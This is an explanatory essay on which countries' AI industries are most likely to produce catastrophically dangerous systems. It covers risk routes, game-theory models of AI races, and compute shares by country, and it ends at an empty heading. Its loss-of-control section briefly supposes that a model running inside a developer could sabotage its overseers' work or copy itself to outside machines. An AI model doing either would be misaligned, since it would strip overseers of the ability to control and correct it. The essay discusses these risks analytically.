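# Which countries' AI industries are most likely to produce catastrophically dangerous AI systems

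## What it means for a dangerous AI system to come from a country

A few companies, most of them based in the United States or China, build the most capable AI systems. They train each system by running a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model can write, reason, produce code and operate other software. Training takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and skilled researchers, who are fairly scarce, and few countries have much of all three. Many researchers and officials worry that such a system could cause a catastrophe, either because people use it as a weapon or because it acts in ways nobody can stop. Where the system came from would then matter, because that determines which governments could have prevented the catastrophe, but a system can come from a country in more than one sense.

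### Basic terms

A *frontier system* is an AI system at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached so far, whether or not it has been released. Unreleased systems count because a developer could lose control of a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI models, defines the frontier by *compute* instead, meaning the processing power used to train and run a system. Its documentation counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out; in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the cut-off was the top ten. Compute is convenient because outsiders can often estimate it when a developer discloses little else, but it is only a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at more than seven times that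 of OpenAI's GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Both compute figures are rough, and either could be off by a factor of 30.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a similar threshold, giving as examples several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk, which threatens humanity's whole long-term future, is a subset of catastrophic risk. Harms such as fraud, bad medical advice and lost jobs fall below the threshold unless they grow enormously.

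Chin also separates the hazard, a potential source of harm, from the event and its consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model may come from one country, the attacker may live in another, and most of the dead may be in a third.

A *national AI ecosystem* is a country's AI developers together with the chips, researchers, money, laws and state bodies they depend on. The risk from a country's AI industry depends on these resources and institutions as well as on how careful each developer is. A careful developer in a country with weak laws has competitors who may be less careful, and a regulator may be closely supervising a careless developer.

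The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). ByteDance, MiniMax, and Baidu are also active in China. Few major developers are based elsewhere. France has Mistral AI, South Korea has LG AI Research, and the United Arab Emirates has the Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else".

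### Three routes to catastrophe

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' wishes in a way they cannot promptly stop. It could begin before release, because developers run their newest models on their own computers, often as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model running there could sabotage its overseers' work or copy itself to outside machines. The danger depends on how capable a system is compared with the controls around it. The location of the most capable systems suggests that the danger is greatest in the United States for now, but a developer some way behind the frontier could have a strong enough model and much worse controls.

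*Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Chin includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, in which the model contributes to the harm by working well. The way a model is released matters as much here as its capability. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut people off. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI found that nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight while the American frontier remained closed, so a model used to cause harm could be Chinese even while American developers hold the lead. Exceptions include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is available only through Alibaba's own service.

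Some would-be attackers also can't run the largest open models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. A criminal group would have to rent or steal powerful hardware, perhaps in yet another country, and the company that owns it might notice.

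A model can also cause harm after someone steals or copies it. A spy or a criminal might take the weights from a developer's servers. A rival might use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to reproduce part of its ability without the weights. The new holder can drop the original *safeguards*, the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. The resulting harm would still be misuse or loss of control, but theft and copying deserve separate treatment because the country that runs a system may no longer be the one that built it. If thieves took an American model and used it from a third country, it would be fair to blame American security for the theft and the third country for what followed.

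Some possible catastrophes fit none of these routes. Chin discusses harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, with no single one as the cause, and harms in which small failures cascade through a tightly connected system. If American and Chinese military AI systems escalated a crisis between the two countries, it would make little sense to ask which country the catastrophe came from.

### What "origin" can mean

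Even if the route is clear, the system's origin might be the country where the developer has its headquarters, the country of the data centre that trained or ran it, the country whose law governs the developer, or the country where the researchers work. For many developers, these are all or nearly all the same country. Google DeepMind is harder to place. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. The head office and many of the researchers are still in London, but the parent company, the money and the chips are American.

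Epoch AI has classified Google DeepMind's models by country in several ways. One table lists Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models that DeepMind published in 2021 and 2022, under the United Kingdom alone, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, under both the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the United States had developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the data behind that statement, and Epoch AI again listed it under both countries. The statement is therefore true only if Google DeepMind counts as American. If the company is classified by its London head office, Britain was narrowly in the lead at the time. By May 2026 Epoch AI was listing Gemini 3 Pro under the United States alone.

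I would be unfair to call this carelessness, since every counting rule handles a company like this badly.

Epoch AI counts large-scale models (those trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations) and assigns an international organisation's models to the country where it is headquartered. It warns that this may understate the contribution of countries with few such models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data and assigns each model to the country where its authors' primary organisation is located. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* assigns a model to every country where at least one of its authors works at an institution, so the same model can count for several countries. The writer Dror Poleg divides a model's training compute equally among its countries. This avoids double counting, but would give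 the UK and the US equal shares of a model made by a London office and its Californian parent company.

The British totals show how much can depend on such choices. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) credited the United Kingdom with 6 large-scale models in October 2024 and, eleven months later, Epoch AI credited it with 41. The database grew in the meantime, but that does not account for a nearly sevenfold rise in Britain when the European Union's total roughly tripled, from 14 to 45. Epoch AI may have changed which country it assigns some developers to. Stanford HAI, which counted a narrower class of "notable" models for 2025 only, found one British model. It credited 12 to Google, including DeepMind. If London researchers worked on several of those, a British total of one is hard to reconcile with the author rule.

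The best way to assign an AI system to a country depends on the purpose. The developer's headquarters matter for decisions about release, because executives usually make them there. Someone who wants to switch off a runaway system needs to know where the data centre is, and by that measure the United States is even more prominent. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there, against about 10% in China. Regulators need to know whose law applies, and several countries' laws may apply at once. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company that sells such a model in the EU has to meet them wherever its head office is. Where the researchers work matters most for know-how, which they take with them when they move.

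### Comparing countries with three factors

It helps to split the risk from a country into three probabilities and multiply them:

**risk from a country = chance that it builds a system capable of catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the failure is not contained**

Each probability is calculated assuming that the previous step has happened: the chance that safeguards fail assumes the country has such a system, and the chance that the failure is not contained assumes safeguards have failed. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. Containment covers anything people can do after the failure, such as shutting the system down, revoking access, repairing the software it is attacking, or treating the sick and stopping an outbreak.

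The numbers in this example are invented. Country A leads in AI and has fairly good safeguards. Country B is much less likely to build a dangerous system, but its safeguards are four times as likely to fail.

| Invented probabilities | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a system capable of catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Failure is not contained | 0.5 | 0.5 |
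| Risk from the country | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Before containment, the risk is 0.04 for both countries (0.8 × 0.05 for A and 0.2 × 0.20 for B). With equal containment they carry the same risk, although A is four times as likely to build the system. A risk ranking would put A far ahead if it considered only capability, and B if it considered only safeguards.

Small changes break the tie. If B's developers release open weights that nobody can recall, its chance of failing to contain the damage might be 0.9, which raises its risk to 0.036. A may also have several developers. If five of them each have a dangerous system and an independent 5% chance of a safeguard failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A's risk is then about 0.09, more than four times the original figure, even though no company has become less careful.

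The calculation also needs a time span. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026. A lag like that could make a large difference to a country's chance of building a dangerous system within a single year, but it makes hardly any difference over ten years unless the gap widens or the leading country uses the extra months to prepare defences that protect everyone.

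If a group in country B steals an AI system from country A and causes a catastrophe with it, the same deaths could be counted against both countries. One consistent rule is to attribute the catastrophe to the country whose developer trained the system, treat the theft as a safeguard failure there, and record separately where the thieves used it. This rule is harsh on A, but it prevents double counting.

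Each of the three factors has to be estimated from different evidence. For the chance of building a dangerous system, the evidence includes investment, benchmark comparisons, and counts of chips, researchers and developers. For safeguards, it includes laboratory tests of how models behave and how easily people get round their protections, incident records, company safety policies and national laws. Containment is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has yet had to contain an AI catastrophe. The best available evidence is how freely models and weights cross borders, whether the law makes developers report failures quickly, and how well developers have dealt with smaller failures. Experts who forecast or rank the danger by country usually combine all three factors implicitly, which makes it hard to tell where they disagree.

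The example also assumes that A and B don't affect each other. A developer that fears a rival may test less and release sooner, so progress in B can raise the chance that safeguards fail in A. Game theorists have built formal models of this kind of race.

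## What game theory says about how racing developers and states treat safety

Several of these models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can speed up by taking fewer precautions. It looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

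### The basic race

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. The other teams never run their AIs, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

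A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when the maximum capability μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and skipping precautions gains a team little.

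Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Overtaking doesn't pay if

**s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e**

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that ratio is above 1. The follower would overtake it at any higher level, and a lower level would add risk without any benefit. In a close race the follower chooses *s* − Δ, which makes its score equal to the leader's, and the more capable team wins the tie.

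If the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.6, the lead is 0.3. The leader's safety is then 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2. The follower stays behind because its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less than 0.2 if it overtakes. The chance of disaster is 50%. It would be 90% with a lead of 0.06, and with a lead of 0.6 or more the leader could choose total safety without being overtaken.

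Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
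| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity because losing is worse for each team. It also rises with the number of teams, because the average gap between first and second place shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five here. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then take large risks and a weak team rarely comes first in a big field. With μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

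Knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether the race is close, so they choose a safety level that suits the average case. Two evenly matched teams that can see each other's capability push each other towards taking no precautions. But seeing a rival's capability can also lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.6, the risk is 58% if each team knows only its own capability and 48% if each also knows the other's.

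### When knowing about a rival helps

In that race the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this for two states. If *k* is a state's score, its chance of winning is

**P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]**

They call *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

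More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from reducing safety, while states that are far apart in capability can see that racing is pointless. They suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. By that reasoning, openness about capabilities would do the most good early in a race.

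The researchers illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America hurried to catch up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. With Sputnik, information sped up the race instead. The 1957 launch showed everyone that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite programme. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it, and the cases are clearer evidence of how fast governments built things than of how much safety they gave up.

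Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to favour openness. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Each firm may hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and to start racing if either cheats. If new systems stay secret inside the company for a while, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can't use knowledge of their rivals to punish cheating.

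Policy specialists disagree too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that the speed is itself the danger, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners. Both could be partly right, since states could share information about what their systems can do without building them any faster.

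### Whether the leader or the follower cuts more safety

In a close race of the basic kind, the follower takes fewer precautions than the leader. Its safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's (0.2 against 0.5 in the example above). But the follower never wins that race, so its recklessness does harm only by putting pressure on the leader. Whether disaster happens depends on the leader's precautions, which get weaker as the lead shrinks.

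In a less decisive race, luck sometimes lets the follower win, and the world then gets the system with the weaker precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser tests a dangerous system of its own. If the two states' safety counted equally in the example, and neither changed its choice, average safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and the risk of disaster would rise to 65%. But both would probably cut their safety further, because each would bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

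There is some experimental evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a two-player race led people to make unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, which lasts nine rounds on average. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and costs money, while an unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 steps and raises their risk of a setback. The setback affects only that player, so the game can't show how people would act if their mistakes could kill everyone. Players in a laboratory also don't have to answer to a ministry or a board.

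A long lead should make the leader safer, but it may make the follower more reckless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible. A state may consider catastrophe much worse than losing the race. Their formulas imply that in a winner-takes-all race with a moderate amount of luck, two equally capable states both race if they think catastrophe is less than 0.76 times as bad as victory is good. If one state has a big enough lead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses however little it fears catastrophe, because it would probably win anyway. The follower still races unless it thinks catastrophe is at least 2.1 times as bad as victory is good.

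Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. In this example, a leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 78% of the time, so what they call a pause is more like careful development than a halt. A government that stopped work completely would run a greater risk of losing the race.

The effect of a large lead also depends on how much the follower hates losing. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that line of work found a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A bigger American lead over China could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how much China's leaders fear an American victory.

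Fudenberg and Koh reach a less worrying conclusion about followers. In the equilibrium where firms show restraint, the follower always races until it draws level. This adds no risk directly, because disaster in their model depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. That assumption seems too optimistic for AI, since a developer can be dangerous without being in the lead. The leader may wait for the follower and safety research to catch up, but if safety is too far behind, it races forever. Its choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that will race regardless ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

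For the United States and China, this suggests that the danger changes with the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers are close behind, much of the danger comes from what American developers do to stay ahead. If they are far behind, American developers have more room to be careful, and the danger from China depends on whether Chinese developers can build a catastrophic system at all and how desperate they are to catch up. The lead measured on benchmarks therefore only partly determines which country is more likely to produce such a system.

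### Racing between countries

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government that thinks it must race, however great the danger, would defeat its own purpose by doing so. The paper examines the case for an American race to *superintelligence*, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. It accepts the two main assumptions of that case: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

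If both are true, they argue, a state that sees its rival about to win has good reason to attack the rival's data centres while it still can. It might steal the technology instead, but then the leader would lose its advantage. A system that could overpower every army would also be the worst system to lose control of. They think a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which would leave the least time for research on control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

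Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

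That low threshold depends on how much the states value mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the states would be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes this view. Its formula for a state's security is the state's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe, which almost guarantees the conclusion that racing is better. The underlying disagreement is about how leaders weigh an immediate fear of being dominated against a less certain fear of disaster.

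Even leaders who fear disaster might race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, it goes ahead, so its decision depends as much on its beliefs about China as on its beliefs about the technology.

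Both sides of this argument assume that AI can give a state a decisive military advantage, which may not be true. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks AI is unlikely to let any state destroy a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike or block its retaliation. If he is right, a state that comes second can still defend itself. If its leaders believe this, they have less reason to race or to attack the state that is ahead.

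### Racing inside a country

The same models apply to companies, and the leading company's closest rival may well be in its own country. In the basic race, the leader's safety depends on the gap to whichever rival is most tempted to overtake. Suppose an American leader has a domestic rival 0.1 behind with enmity 0.4, and a Chinese rival 0.4 behind with enmity 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Without that rival, the leader's safety would be 0.4. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail by seven months on average, but that gap may do little to make the leader careful if another American company is only weeks behind.

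In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much this domestic competition might matter. In Gan's model, each company divides its compute between research on more capable AI, safety research and customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts in every field. Each company bears only part of the extra risk it creates, but gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner and a better chance of winning the market.

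| Companies in Gan's race | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would put half their compute into research. The percentages therefore don't indicate the actual risk, but comparing them shows how strongly competition could affect it under those assumptions.

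One careful company makes much less difference than a rule that binds every company. In Gan's main case, the other companies don't react to a small slowdown by one company and only partly match a large one. More safety research helps, but the companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

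Open research gives more favourable results. If every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Open-weight releases of the kind common in China fall well short of that. As Gan points out, real releases come with a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. A country with several evenly matched companies may therefore be dangerous even without a foreign competitor, and both the United States and China fit that description better than that of a country with one dominant company.

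### Where the assumptions are weakest

All these results depend on safety measures slowing development, and sometimes they don't. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied to Armstrong and colleagues that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. That is plausible for ordinary reliability, because customers notice when a product fails, but less plausible for the failures that matter for catastrophic risk, which are rare disasters and failures that appear only in much more capable systems.

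Racing can also reduce safety even if no one cuts the safety budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that developers use AI systems to help with safety research. If they replace each system twice as quickly, they have half as long to learn from it before the next arrives. But delay helps only if it produces useful research. In Gan's model, if developers learn nothing from safety research, a slower race only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems.

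Assuming that one winner takes everything may make racing look too attractive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with two evenly matched states and a safe loss worth nothing, each state holds back, provided the other does, once it thinks catastrophe is 0.76 times as bad as victory is good. If a safe loss is worth 30% of a safe win, that threshold falls to 0.23. But if second place is worth having, followers may also keep going after the leader has finished, and each new system brings another chance of disaster.

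Treating a country as one player leaves out most of its politics. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government facing an election every four years may choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the United States and China as two identical players, acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be players too. A government could fail to restrain its own companies even if it wanted to, but it could also impose a rule on all of them at once, which no company can do.

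Finally, nearly all the models assume that a disaster would hurt every player equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ, reasoning that democracies take more care than autocracies to avoid casualties in war and might also try harder to avoid a technological disaster. On that assumption, races involving autocracies are more dangerous, partly because a democracy cuts its own safety when it faces an autocracy. But care over soldiers' lives is weak evidence of how a government would handle AI, and the comparison doesn't cover companies. The assumption of equal harm is least realistic for misuse. If an AI system mostly endangers people in other countries, its developer and its government have less reason to be careful than they do in these models.

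## Counts of AI chips and data centres by country

In the models of racing, the danger depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. One part of a country's lead is its supply of advanced AI chips, which outsiders can count fairly well because only a few companies make them and most of them cross a border before reaching their buyers.

Compute matters because a developer can't train the largest models without a lot of it. The number of operations in a training run is

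**chips × peak operations per chip per second × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds**

A training run takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips. Developers with more chips can also run more experiments and so test more ideas. Every AI agent needs chips to run, so a country's chip stock limits how many agents can work there at once, including any that have escaped human control.

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't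 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### How Epoch AI estimates national shares

Customs records are the main source for the October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A chip bound for a data centre elsewhere therefore passes through customs at least twice, and more often if a manufacturer in a third country builds it into a server. Epoch AI uses these records to estimate where the chips ended up, then adds the chips that China makes for itself.

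The American share of compute is still growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, and its average chip has a little over half the computing power of the world average.

Epoch AI has separately estimated who owns the chips. It calculates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's reported revenue, checks the result against the shipments Nvidia has disclosed, and assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% from customs records is largely a coincidence, because these five American companies also have data centres abroad, and the United States also contains chips that belong to others.

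Epoch AI also keeps a list of AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. It estimates each cluster's performance from announcements and news reports, then adds up the estimates for each country. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance on the list and China had 15%.

The May 2025 and October 2026 figures differ partly because AI compute grew quickly between them. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, about 70% of the compute that exists at any time is less than a year old, so most of the compute in the October figure was added after the May count.

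The cluster list is also incomplete. It included only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and a list of well-publicised sites easily misses smaller ones. Countries other than the United States and China had about 10% of the compute in the cluster count, against 18% in the customs count. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound because much of China's infrastructure is opaque. But missing Chinese clusters would have made China's 15% share too low, so they can't explain why the later figure is even lower. The customs estimate is the better guide to total compute.

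### Why Chinese figures put China higher

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, has published a very different split of 39% for China and 31% for the United States. CAICT defines computing capacity more broadly. Its *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a report on AI computing services, divides capacity into general computing, "intelligent" computing for AI, and supercomputing. General computing includes the ordinary servers behind websites and payment systems, which Epoch AI leaves out.

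The 39% is probably a share of intelligent computing alone, because CAICT has ranked the United States first overall. The Hindu reported that CAICT's 2021 white paper gave China 52% of intelligent computing and the United States 19%, but put China second in total capacity, 5 percentage points behind the United States.

CAICT also builds its totals from server shipments. Its *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) counted 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers over six years, and put China's total at 33% of the world's. Shipments include machines that later stood idle or did little AI work. The early white papers are also badly out of date, because the world's AI compute grows more than a hundredfold in four years at a rate of 3.3-fold a year.

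More recent Chinese totals are close to Epoch AI's estimates. China's National Data Administration counted 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2025 and ranked the country second in the world, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chinese totals generally refer to 16-bit operations, according to Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), and an H100 performs about one petaflop of those, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies just under 2 million for the same date. The official total is about 8% of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

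The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much compute the rest of the world has. Claims that China has a huge hidden stock are also doubtful. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the industry ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops with China's total in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. But the Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic and covers only machines whose owners submit results. If the ministry's figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

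Some Chinese experts also put the United States well ahead. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September 2026 that the United States had 46% of global computing capacity and China had 21%. Wu spoke of computing capacity in general, so these figures probably include ordinary servers.

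| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known AI clusters | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| CAICT | Probably "intelligent" computing | 31% | 39% |
| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | Computing capacity, probably of all kinds | 46% | 21% |

### What American export controls restrict

China's share is low partly because of American policy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and a year later it tightened the rules. The rules measure chips by total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 scores about 16,000 (roughly 2,000 × 8). Chips well above 4,800 fall into the most tightly controlled category, as Compute Law Blog explained in May 2026. Exporters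 need a licence to send these chips, or servers that contain them, to China, Macau and many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

A licence requirement can be close to a ban or a formality, depending on how many licences officials grant. American policy on chip exports to China has also changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier rules, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by the time the US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports.

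Something similar has happened with the H200, a more powerful chip. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Beijing had let some in, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing's own decisions are therefore now holding down China's share too. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the 600,000 chips would add nearly a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

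The controls also restrict the tools and parts that China needs to make its own chips. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors, and they have trouble getting high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

A Chinese company can generally rent American chips in a data centre outside China, provided that it isn't on a sanctions list and doesn't break the rules on what the chips may be used for. This makes the controls less effective at limiting what Chinese developers can train, although the chips stay in a country where another government could shut them down. Whether the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how both sides respond to them.

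### Huawei and the Horinger data centre

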